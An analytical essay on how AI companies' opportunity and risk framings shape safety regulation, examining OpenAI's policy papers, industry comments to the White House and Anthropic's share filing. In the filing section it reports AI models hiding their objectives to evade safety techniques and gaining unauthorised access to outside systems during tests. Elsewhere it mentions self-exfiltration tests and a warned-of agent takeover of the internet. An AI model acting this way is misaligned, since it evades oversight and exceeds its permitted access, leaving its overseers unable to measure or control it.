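# How industry framings of AI as an opportunity affect safety and regulation

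## What does it mean to present AI as an opportunity?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence and their investors often describe it as an opportunity for economic growth, jobs, medical cures and national strength. Many add that heavy regulation would endanger those gains. Critics say this framing has made governments slower to pass safety rules and the companies less careful. The dispute matters most for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because their products bear most directly on *catastrophic risk*, the chance of mass death, loss of human control over AI, human extinction, or harm on a similar scale. Some of these companies have supported safety laws that others fought, and some of their leaders have warned of extinction in one setting and promised abundance in another.

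The critics' argument depends on a chain of events: someone presents AI in a certain way, other people think or act differently, and a law or a budget changes as a result. Communication scholars developed terms for the early steps well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

### Frames and framing effects

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as choosing to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that favours a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, in which reporters picked out foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression and commended American support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements. What a speaker leaves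 out can matter as much as what they include, because an audience can hardly weigh an alternative it never hears about.

A *framing effect* is a change in opinion that comes from which considerations a message stresses. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), explained it with a simple model, in which a person's attitude to a policy is a weighted sum:

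attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Here vᵢ is the person's rating of the policy on consideration i, and wᵢ is the weight of that consideration. A voter might rate a safety law +4 for preventing accidents and −3 for its effect on growth. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, her total is +1.9 and she supports the law. If the weights are swapped, her total is −0.9 and she opposes it, even though she has learned nothing new about accidents or growth. Ordinary persuasion changes v instead, for example by convincing her that the law would slow growth more than she thought. Real messages about AI usually change both v and w.

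In the best-known demonstration of framing, which Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72 percent chose the cautious programme when told it would save 200 people, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 would die. The two descriptions are logically identical, so the shift looks like an error. Descriptions of AI are rarely identical in this way, because talk of cures and talk of engineered pandemics direct attention to different facts. Entman also cites a closer parallel, a survey finding that most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. People who shift in a case like that may be responding sensibly to a consideration they had neglected. So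 even if optimistic talk were shown to change opinion on AI, that would not prove that anyone had misled the public.

What a speaker thinks AI means is distinct from what the speaker wants done about it. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford drew this distinction in 1988, in work on protest movements. *Diagnostic* framing identifies a problem and whom to blame, and *prognostic* framing proposes the remedy. *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a later review (Benford and Snow, 2000), observed that a diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies that seem reasonable, without determining which one people choose. American campaigners against the death penalty, for example, shared a diagnosis but split into abolitionists, who wanted to end the practice, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time.

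Whether someone sees AI as an opportunity or a danger doesn't determine how cautiously they want it developed. A person may see it as an enormous opportunity and want strict testing because they believe one disaster would end public tolerance for it. Another may think AI is deadly and want to go faster so that a careful developer develops it before a careless one does.

Politicians who present AI as an opportunity usually also propose policies to promote it. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and found 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. They used a language model, checked against human coders, to classify how each speech presented AI separately from the policies it proposed. Speeches that presented AI mainly as a threat leaned strongly toward regulation, while those that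 presented it mainly as an opportunity overwhelmingly favoured investment and support for adoption. This correlation doesn't show which comes first, since a party that already wants to subsidise the industry may present AI as an opportunity for that reason.

### Three claims in one frame

The *opportunity frame* presents AI chiefly as a source of gain that policy should help to capture, while the *risk frame* presents it chiefly as a source of harm that policy should prevent. The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law built on the risk frame. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four classes, from unacceptable to minimal risk, and attaches different duties to each.

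People who use the opportunity frame tend to run three claims together, and the claims need different evidence.

The simplest version of the opportunity framing is the claim that AI will bring large gains. This is an argument against safety rules only if one also assumes that the rules would reduce or delay those gains.

The *race argument* is that if rules at home slow developers down, a rival country, usually China, will take the lead and the benefits that go with it. This argument works only if the rules slow developers by a meaningful amount, the rival keeps going at full speed, and being ahead matters a good deal.

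The *cost-of-delay argument* holds that slowing AI does harm because its benefits then arrive later or never. Although this argument presents AI as an opportunity, it is also a claim about danger. It has victims (patients who die before a cure arrives) and culprits (whoever caused the delay), which is all that Snow and Benford's diagnostic framing requires. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) found the same structure in a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, where the enemy is a future of stagnation, fear and regulatory overreach.

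All three claims are compatible with AI being risky. The race argument is even stronger if AI is dangerous, because a dangerous technology is worse for a rival to control. A person who stresses the harm of delay can also accept that AI is risky and judge delay to be worse. In parliamentary speeches by liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, Chueri and Törnberg estimate that about 80 to 86 percent of those with a clear diagnosis invoked opportunity, and around a third invoked threat. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some speeches must have contained both. The threats were to jobs and working conditions, but a speaker could combine opportunity with extinction risk in the same way. Because the two frames can appear together, it is useful to look at which one a speaker develops in detail and which one they mention only briefly.

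### One bill, described twice

A hypothetical bill in a US state legislature would require developers to let outside testers examine each new frontier model before its release. The testers would check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its operators' control. Testing could take up to 90 days. If the model failed, a state office could block its release until the developer fixed the fault.

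A senator who favours the risk frame defends the bill by arguing that companies are about to release systems whose abilities they do not fully understand. One bad release could kill so many people that no court could make up for the harm. For now the public has to rely on *voluntary commitments*, promises that no law enforces and that a company under pressure from competitors can quietly drop. The senator adds that nobody sells a new drug without testing it, and that 90 days is a small burden.

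Her colleague, who favours the opportunity frame, starts with cancer. He says AI is helping researchers find treatments and each generation of models does it better, but the bill would delay every new generation by 90 days. Chinese developers would not face that delay. A giant company could withstand it but a start-up might not, and the wait would grow if fifty states each wrote their own test. He agrees that safety matters, and says this is why Congress should set one national standard with *preemption*, so that federal law displaces the state rules.

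The two senators could agree on every line of the bill and still describe it differently. Both mention the 90-day wait, but she presents it as a requirement and he presents it as a delay. Both also appeal to hypothetical people, either the victims of an accident that might not happen or the patients whom a faster cure might have saved. She leaves out the harm that waiting could do, and he leaves out what the testers might find. Neither answers several questions that should decide the matter: how often models would fail, how much a 90-day wait would delay a cure, and whether Chinese developers face tests of their own. A legislature that hears only one of the speeches is less likely to ask these questions.

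### Three routes from message to outcome

Presenting AI as an opportunity could affect safety by influencing officials, the public, or the people who pay for AI. Showing each effect would require different evidence.

Officials can narrow a policy debate by leaving options out of it. Entman's example is the months before the 1991 Gulf War, when American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and didn't discuss negotiation. Critics who wanted negotiation therefore got little coverage, won few followers and put little pressure on anyone to widen the debate. Something similar may happen when officials talk about AI. *Regulating AI (2026)* found that reports by US state policy committees often presented AI as unavoidable and revolutionary, gave disproportionate weight to industry voices, and largely left out the option of slowing or refusing adoption. The committees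 still proposed rules, such as risk assessments for biased systems, so if the opportunity frame had an effect, it was on the range of rules they considered.

Policymakers who know that they do not understand AI turn to those who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies who supply the advice have interests of their own. This dependence makes it easier for the industry to shape regulation to serve itself instead of the public, which is known as *regulatory capture*. The same article warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate out of fear can also end up with captured rules, so framing AI as a risk does not prevent capture.

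Presenting AI as an opportunity can affect regulation through public opinion only if the message changes what people think about regulation and legislators care what people think. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data, found that the strongest influence on whether people saw AI as an opportunity was the belief that it would make life easier. That belief could come from an advertisement or from using a chatbot that helped with a tax form, so industry messaging is not necessarily its source.

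Presenting AI as an opportunity can steer investors and firms by shaping their expectations, even if no voter or government official changes their mind. Management scholars call a frame *strategic* when a firm or industry adopts it deliberately to advance its interests. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) apply this idea to AI and describe an older case from the waste industry. For years people spoke of "resource recovery", which lumped recycling together with burning rubbish. Advocates got "resource recovery and recycling" into use, which made the advantages of recycling easier to see, and the industry expanded rapidly.

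The promise of vast gains from AI attracts capital, which then has to earn a return. Oldenburg and Papyshev report a similar argument by the scholars Bareis and Katzenbach, who studied AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and described a self-reinforcing "lock-in", in which investments must produce returns and promises must be fulfilled. The effect on safety is hard to predict, because capital pays for *safety investment* (the money, computing power, staff and time a developer spends to make its models safe) but also makes it more expensive to delay a release.

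### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The companies that spread the opportunity message also lobby, fund political campaigns and build the technology. All of these activities are usually under way when a safety bill fails. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes a California governor's veto of a broad AI bill to "intense lobbying" by the companies. That may be correct, but a lobbyist's meeting with a governor is largely talk, some of it about jobs and growth. A veto alone doesn't show whether a governor yielded to that argument, to the prospect of well-funded opposition, or to fear that employers would leave the state.

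Party also affects how politicians frame AI, and may affect how voters respond. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described AI as a threat to work, while parties of the right mostly described it as an opportunity, consistent with their existing beliefs about business. Holding office also seems to matter, since governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to speak of opportunity, even after controlling for party family, country and year. *Framing Effects* summarizes a 2015 study by Bechtel and colleagues of a Swiss referendum on immigration, which found that frames and party cues reinforced voters' existing partisan attachments regardless of which side the message supported.

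Governments may also present AI as an opportunity without any influence from industry. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that every African national AI strategy it examined presented AI as a means of development, generally treating risk as secondary. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Countries that hope to catch up with richer ones already have reason to want growth, though foreign companies may well have encouraged them to seek it through AI. Officials may also become more optimistic because of AI's actual benefits, such as faster drug discovery if AI does deliver it.

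Much of the writing on AI narratives does not address these difficulties. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) states that narratives affect the design, use and regulation of AI, but he examines the narratives without measuring those effects. Oldenburg and Papyshev studied one text for each of three camps, which is enough to show how the camps reason but not whom they have influenced. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone.

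Better evidence comes in a few forms, all partial. Researchers can show different messages to randomly chosen groups, which separates the message's effect from those of money and party but reveals little about how a governor responds to pressure from lobbyists. Drafts and consultation records can show whether a company's wording or preferred exemption appeared in a law after the company asked for it. The message's own effect would be clearest in cases where optimistic talk changed while spending, party control and the technology stayed roughly the same, but in AI politics since 2023 all four have tended to change together.

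## What do AI developers promise, and does it change with the audience?

AI developers promise much the same gains to everyone: cures, growth, jobs and a stronger country. Their statements about rules vary far more, both between companies and between one company's audiences. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has put its case to the US government in three main policy papers since January 2025, and these show how its position has changed.

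### OpenAI's papers for Washington

OpenAI published *AI in America* (2025), which it calls its Economic Blueprint, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The document promises better health care and education, faster science, tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs and a "reindustrialization" of the country. It also says that everyone's life could soon be better than anyone's is now.

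OpenAI bases much of its argument about the harm of delay on the history of cars. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag, and limited cars to 4 miles per hour. OpenAI argues that rules like this stunted the British car industry while American officials helped theirs to grow. This is a fair warning against foolish rules, but OpenAI doesn't show that any AI rule under discussion is as crude, and it accepts in the same paper that drivers and developers both need "common-sense standards". OpenAI also argues that America is in a race with China for investment. An estimated $175 billion in global funds is waiting for AI projects, and OpenAI warns that whatever America fails to attract will flow to projects backed by China.

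On safety, OpenAI proposes that the government create a "defined, voluntary pathway" for developers and national security agencies to design and run tests together and share information about threats. In return, participating companies would receive preemption, meaning that states could no longer enforce their own rules on the same risks against them. Preemption would bind the states, but developers could decline to join, and OpenAI proposes no consequence for a model that does badly on the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, found some good ideas in the Blueprint but objected that OpenAI conceded very little in return for total preemption. ARI pointed out that two years earlier the company had been stressing the risks of frontier models and the importance of government oversight.

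That March, in proposals for the White House's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for "freedom of intelligence", meaning the freedom to use and benefit from AI. It wanted this freedom protected from both autocrats and "layers of laws and bureaucracy", which treats ordinary legislation as a threat alongside dictatorship.

The paper that OpenAI sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025 is mostly about electricity. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, cites an internal analysis which found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years. A trillion dollars is about 3 percent of annual US GDP, so a good part of that gain could come from construction, regardless of what the models in the data centres do. Lehane also reports that OpenAI's own building plans would need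 about 20 percent of the existing workforce in trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. He presents this as an opportunity for American workers, though he could equally have presented it as a warning about bottlenecks.

Lehane gives China as the reason to hurry. By his figures, it added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He asks for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, roughly double the US figure for 2024, along with tax credits covering AI servers and data centres, grants and loans for manufacturers, a strategic reserve of copper and other materials, and faster environmental permits.

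Safety appears under the last of the paper's four headings, national security. Lehane wants Congress to offer "liability protections", such as preemption of state laws on frontier safety, to companies that volunteer to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. He also makes requests that would help safety work directly, including more staff and technical resources for the centre and exemptions that would let companies test models for chemical and biological dangers without waiting for an export licence. Other requests would restrain future rules. He argues that federal regulation should carry expiry dates and "should not outpace consensus-based standards". Developers help write such standards, so they would gain some say over how soon the rules could come.

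OpenAI changed its tone in April 2026, when its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as the world moves toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans. The company now paired promises of growth with proposals for sharing it. The newsletter OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists them: a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, higher pay or shorter hours when AI raises productivity, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and a tax system that relies more on capital as wages become less important. According to CADE's *OpenAI outlines policy proposals on economic and safety impacts of advanced AI*, the company also named dangers, including job loss, misuse, weaker human oversight and the concentration of economic power.

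The safety proposals also went further. OpenAI now wanted a system for reporting AI failures and near-misses to the authorities, plans for containing a dangerous model, and an international network of AI institutes. It also wanted to prepare for a future in which a "narrow set of highly capable models" would require audits before and after release. Those audits would be binding, unlike anything either of the 2025 papers offered for frontier models. But OpenAI didn't specify in the list which models would qualify, who would enforce the audits or what would happen to a company that refused one, and it described all the ideas as "early and exploratory". It firmly committed only to research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for its own software, and a workshop in Washington to discuss the ideas.

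OpenAI's position shifted again two months later. In 2025 the company had complained about a "patchwork" of state rules, but *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) credited California, New York and Illinois with "harmonized approaches" to frontier safety and urged the federal government to build on them. OpenAI may have changed its mind or adjusted to state laws that were coming anyway, and the papers alone don't show which.

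### Too little regulation, or too much government?

Critics attacked the April 2026 paper from opposite directions. The harshest verdict, reported in Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), came from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He objected less to the ideas than to their prospects. A wealth fund or a new tax base is politically difficult to achieve, he argued, and won't emerge simply because a company has described it, so OpenAI could look ambitious without risking having to live under such policies. He thought a better version would put the industry's lobbying skill and political money behind the agenda.

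Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, compares OpenAI's 2026 policy paper with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill included outside audits of frontier models, incident reporting and a public computing cluster. OpenAI's paper proposes similar measures for all three, yet the company had opposed the bill and lobbied for the veto. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a single state making the rules, or to the bill's details, rather than to its aims. That explanation fits what OpenAI had been saying about state laws, but it would be more convincing if the company had backed a federal bill with the same contents at the time.

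Other readers were less hostile. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on earlier ones that were "even more floaty and high-level". He liked its calls for audits and incident reporting, and hoped OpenAI's leaders would stop helping to attack politicians who proposed such measures. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate technology adviser, agreed with the paper's account of the problems but found little new in its solutions. She had heard them all at the Senate's nine AI policy forums in 2023 and 2024, and said a mechanism for carrying them out was missing. Lucia Velasco, an economist who formerly led AI policy at a United Nations technology office, considered the paper useful for setting an agenda, provided the discussion OpenAI had started extended beyond the company.

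Writing from a libertarian perspective in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, Nicastro (2026) praised the portable benefits, the help for new businesses and the expansion of energy supply, but rejected nearly everything that would enlarge the state. He argued that higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income would discourage investment in start-ups and research, citing Cato Institute work that associates higher corporate tax rates with less research spending and fewer patents. He also thought that a government whose state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt should not manage a national wealth fund.

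Nicastro feared that the government would adopt these proposals, while Leicht was sure it would not. They disagree about how OpenAI will use its influence, and the text of a white paper is poor evidence of that. The June call for a federal framework somewhat weakens the charge of nihilism, because Congress could plausibly pass a frontier safety law. But the call doesn't address the wealth fund or the taxes, and Leicht's suspicion about those remains reasonable.

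### Where the developers disagree

The other developers are easiest to compare in the spring of 2025, when they all responded to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The White House published 10,068 comments. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the full set into six worldviews, including "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk". Technology companies and their investors generally wanted American leadership and light regulation, but the researchers found the private sector otherwise "far from monolithic".

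Developers differed on mandatory testing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that if AI systems proved to pose critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It also asked the government to preserve its AI Safety Institute. No other large developer that Carvão and colleagues discuss went as far. Microsoft stressed trust, reasoning that customers will not adopt AI unless they trust both the technology and the people deploying it. It favoured sector-specific rules built on existing law and a voluntary federal risk framework. Google offered to publish technical reports on its models and asked for preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. It also wanted rules to depend on how AI is used, since an autocorrect feature does not carry the same risks as a tool in an emergency room. Rules based on use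 suit medical errors better than catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

The firms also split over whether to let others download their models, though Meta and Anthropic both argued that America must stay ahead of China. Meta called open-source AI "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership" and opposed export controls on open model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argued that such controls would only weaken the United States and help rivals like China. Anthropic wanted tighter security at the leading laboratories and treaties that would bring countries at high risk of chip smuggling into line with American export controls. It warned that the theft of even one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime".

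Investors were generally more hostile to regulation than the developers they fund. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, asked the government to spare developers "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". On this view, the government should regulate only after a concrete harm appears. There is a decent case for waiting when harms are small and reversible, since early rules are often badly aimed and start-ups can least afford them, but for catastrophic risk it means acting only after the catastrophe. True Ventures described mandatory assessments of algorithms as a "gut punch to startups". General Catalyst's policy institute also wanted preemption but combined it with federal investment in research centres and training at community colleges, so not all investors wanted the government to stay out of AI.

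These positions tend to match each firm's business. Meta was giving its models away, Microsoft supplies cautious corporations and government agencies, Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in start-ups, and Anthropic sells access to closed models and relies on a reputation for care. That doesn't make any of them insincere, since a company may well choose its business because of what it believes.

The quotations are stronger evidence than the classifications. In the researchers' trial run, two language models agreed on about 85 percent of the worldview labels, so the labels are fairly stable, but a human expert might not choose the same ones. The researchers also instructed the model to count talk of American leadership in a global contest as the view of a "national security hawk", so that label reflects a style of argument that almost every company had adopted. Only 16 of the comments came from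 the group the researchers call Big Tech. The companies were also replying to an administration that had just ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership, which gave them a reason to emphasize leadership whatever their own views.

A second comparison suggests that the shared style is older than that administration. Stone (2024), in *How advocates for safer and equitable AI are losing the framing war*, analysed the metaphors in about 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US. The sample covered political leaders, legislators, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and members of the public, and much of it came from committee hearings. Stone used a catalogue of 22 "narrative frames", each of which implies who acts, for what purpose and by what means. Industry speakers repeatedly used the frame of a race, in which everybody should want the prize, the contest has already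 begun and rules exist to keep it fair. This frame leaves out the question of whether to race at all. Advocates and academics used a mix of many metaphors, and war was a prominent one.

Stone's boldest claim is that the advocates' war metaphors help the companies. He argues that people who hear they are under attack look for an enemy, settle on a foreign state, and then want a national champion to win the race. This is plausible, but he inferred it from the logic of the metaphors and did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. The published talk also gives no figures for how often each group used each metaphor. His own example of the race metaphor, the industry's favourite, complicates his argument because the speaker was using it to ask for safety requirements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US congressional committee that developers competing to be first should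 have to pass safety tests and audits along the way.

### What the public hears

Altman and Amodei each published an essay for general readers in the autumn of 2024. In *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, Altman predicts a leap in prosperity. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is roughly ten times as long and more hedged. In it, he imagines the defeat of most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and the lasting victory of liberal democracy.

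In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared the two by close reading and found that they share four rhetorical moves despite their different styles. Both writers say they are not prophets and then make prophecies. They present advanced AI as the next stage of history, which makes other paths look outdated before anyone has argued against them. They acknowledge real risks but stay optimistic overall. And they make companies like their own seem essential to a good future without mentioning those companies' commercial interests.

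The treatment of risk matters most here. Both men tell readers that AI is dangerous, so neither can fairly be accused of hiding it. But both describe the gains at length and fit the dangers into a hopeful story, so a reader who finishes either essay wanting the technology sooner is responding to its emphasis.

Barkett argues that because two rivals with every reason to sound different sounded alike, their shared position must partly explain the similarity. Two essays are limited evidence for that claim. Barkett chose them because they belonged to the same genre and appeared within weeks of each other, and a visionary essay by almost anyone will look ahead and sound hopeful. The paper concedes that imitation and common market pressures may explain part of the likeness, and that close reading can't show whether readers were persuaded. However, at least one promise was repeated unchanged to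 a different audience. The line in OpenAI's Blueprint about everyone's life becoming better than anyone's is now came from Altman's essay.

The language on OpenAI's website differs from that of both the essay and the policy papers. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles posted there between December 2015 and July 2025, together with 180 of the company's research publications. They tracked 75 concepts by year, grouped related phrases with software, and read the texts that mentioned ethics, including 30 of the publications. In the 2024 web articles, forms of "safe" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times, while phrases about benefiting humanity appeared 18 times and "ethics" 7 times. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 17.2 percent of the publications, which address an academic audience, but in only 3.8 percent of the web articles.

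OpenAI leads with growth and energy in its papers for the White House but fills its own website with the language of safety. Wilfley and colleagues count the word "safe" the same way whether it appears in a warning or a reassurance, and the yearly totals may have climbed partly because OpenAI was publishing more. They studied only one firm and didn't measure talk of growth, jobs or cures, so their counts can't show whether opportunity or risk got more room. They conclude that OpenAI engaged in "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to protect the firm's reputation. But they found few uses of the word "ethics", which is odd evidence for that conclusion, and they leave it to later research to compare the company's words with its practice.

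### What investors hear

Anthropic wrote its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for prospective shareholders and filed it with US securities regulators on 26 October 2026, before its first public sale of shares. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages describing risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the filing of SpaceX, a rival. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when Meta went public.

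Many of those words concern ordinary business trouble, such as losing key staff or paying for computing power that customers turn out not to want. Others are extraordinary for a share offering, including Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, identified several more specific admissions. Claude models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the work meant to detect its misalignment. Models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". A catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Mills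 adds that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, though the company found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own.

Anthropic's filing reads very differently from *Machines of Loving Grace*, and much of the contrast comes from the law. A company selling shares in the United States must disclose what could hurt the investment, and it risks lawsuits if it leaves out a danger it knows about. An essay carries no such duty. The essay is also two years older, and the models became far more capable in between. Anthropic has also warned the public, not just shareholders. Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Ortutay reports that in September 2026, a month before the filing, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm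 of agents that takes over the internet. This case therefore gives little support to the theory that AI companies tell investors about dangers they conceal from the public.

Commentators disagreed about whether the filing was alarming or soothing. Mills called its warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings and found the document unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), a close reader of the company's documents, thought in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it played down the danger "quite a lot", treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem and tried to sound like it came from a normal company. They can both be right, because Mills compared Anthropic with other firms that have sold shares, while Mowshowitz compared the filing with what Anthropic usually says. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that a document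 about dangers to shareholders says little about the dangers to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. Under the present rules, a danger matters in such a filing when it threatens the value of the shares. Even the passages on rogue AI tend to end with the harm it would do to Anthropic's business.

The audience makes the clearest difference when developers discuss regulation. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic recommended mandatory tests to protect the country. Its IPO filing presents government action largely as a risk to the company. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, the company warns that an accident with any developer's model could set off "sweeping regulatory responses" that damage its business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, highlights another warning, that the company's positions in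 support of safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action" against it. The company had reason to worry, because the Department of War had responded to its refusal to allow government use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons by designating it a supply chain risk.

A company can consistently recommend a rule to a government and tell shareholders what it might cost. If it supported safety laws but hid the expense, it would be deceiving its investors. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, while slowing frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing understates how much the company would pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic appears less committed to caution when it addresses investors, who would bear the cost.

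## Are warnings of catastrophe also a way to sell AI?

Some critics think warnings of danger serve the AI industry better than talk of opportunity. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He starts with a meeting in December 1953, when executives of several US cigarette companies gathered at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking up the harm but placing it in the future.

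His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023, Elon Musk and several other executives urged a halt to new language models, but none of them stopped. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about human extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its words, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

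This shows that a head of government picked up a phrase from an open letter, but not that the phrase weakened the law. The law also faced other pressures in the same months. Mistral, a French AI start-up, was lobbying for an exemption from part of the Act, and lobbyists in Europe were appealing to national interests to win easier rules for local companies.

Critics who distrust the warnings make three claims. One is that the warnings advertise the product, because a machine that could end civilisation must be very capable. Another is that they distract people from the harm AI already does. The last is that they lead to rules only large firms can afford to meet. These claims need different evidence and can conflict, since a company that wants to distract legislators from regulating has a different aim from one that wants strict regulation.

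### What the developers asked for in 2023

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. When a senator asked which abilities should trigger the rules, he suggested manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. He proposed lighter requirements for smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects.

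Another witness, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, also supported an agency, but warned that rules might achieve little except to "keep out the little players". The third, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and at first said no new agency was needed. One of the two companies at the hearing therefore resisted the main proposal, although the hearing is often remembered as the moment when the industry asked to be regulated.

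Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Kayser-Bril describes it as a letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out the many academic scientists who also signed.

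### Does danger advertise the product?

Altman's testimony offers some support for the advertising theory. Shortly before he called for regulation, he told senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its latest model. He said it was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. He was warning about future models in general while praising the one OpenAI was selling. A senator could have concluded that AI was powerful and that OpenAI was the responsible company to buy it from. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, raises a related worry that talk of safety can give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety".

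But frightening people about your own product is usually bad for business. Kayser-Bril himself points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk or the scale of accidents at its reactors. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. It is also a reason to doubt that the strategy is purely commercial, because warning of extinction invites regulation and gives customers a reason to stay away. The warning works as an advertisement only if the impression of power helps sales more than the fear hurts them.

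A sincere warning and a sales pitch can use the same words, so one way to tell them apart is to look at what the speaker gives up. A company gives something up when it delays a model or supports a law that would bind it, but not when it only forecasts danger. The executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 and kept building do badly on this test. But an executive could honestly want everyone to pause and still refuse to go first, because a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors without stopping them.

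A warning is also more credible when it is about a fault in the speaker's own product, and when the speaker repeats it to people who might take their money elsewhere. Anthropic did both in its 2026 share filing, though partly because the law required it.

People with no AI product to sell have also warned of catastrophe, which is the best reason to reject the theory that the warnings are only marketing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind today's systems, both signed the extinction statement. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. The worry also predates ChatGPT. In a survey of machine-learning researchers published in 2018, four years before its release, the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability to an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI.

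Academics have interests of their own, including grants and attention, and some of the researchers surveyed may have worked for technology companies. But their agreement means that the industry didn't invent the warning. It doesn't show whether any particular executive is sincere, and an executive can believe the warning and still find it useful.

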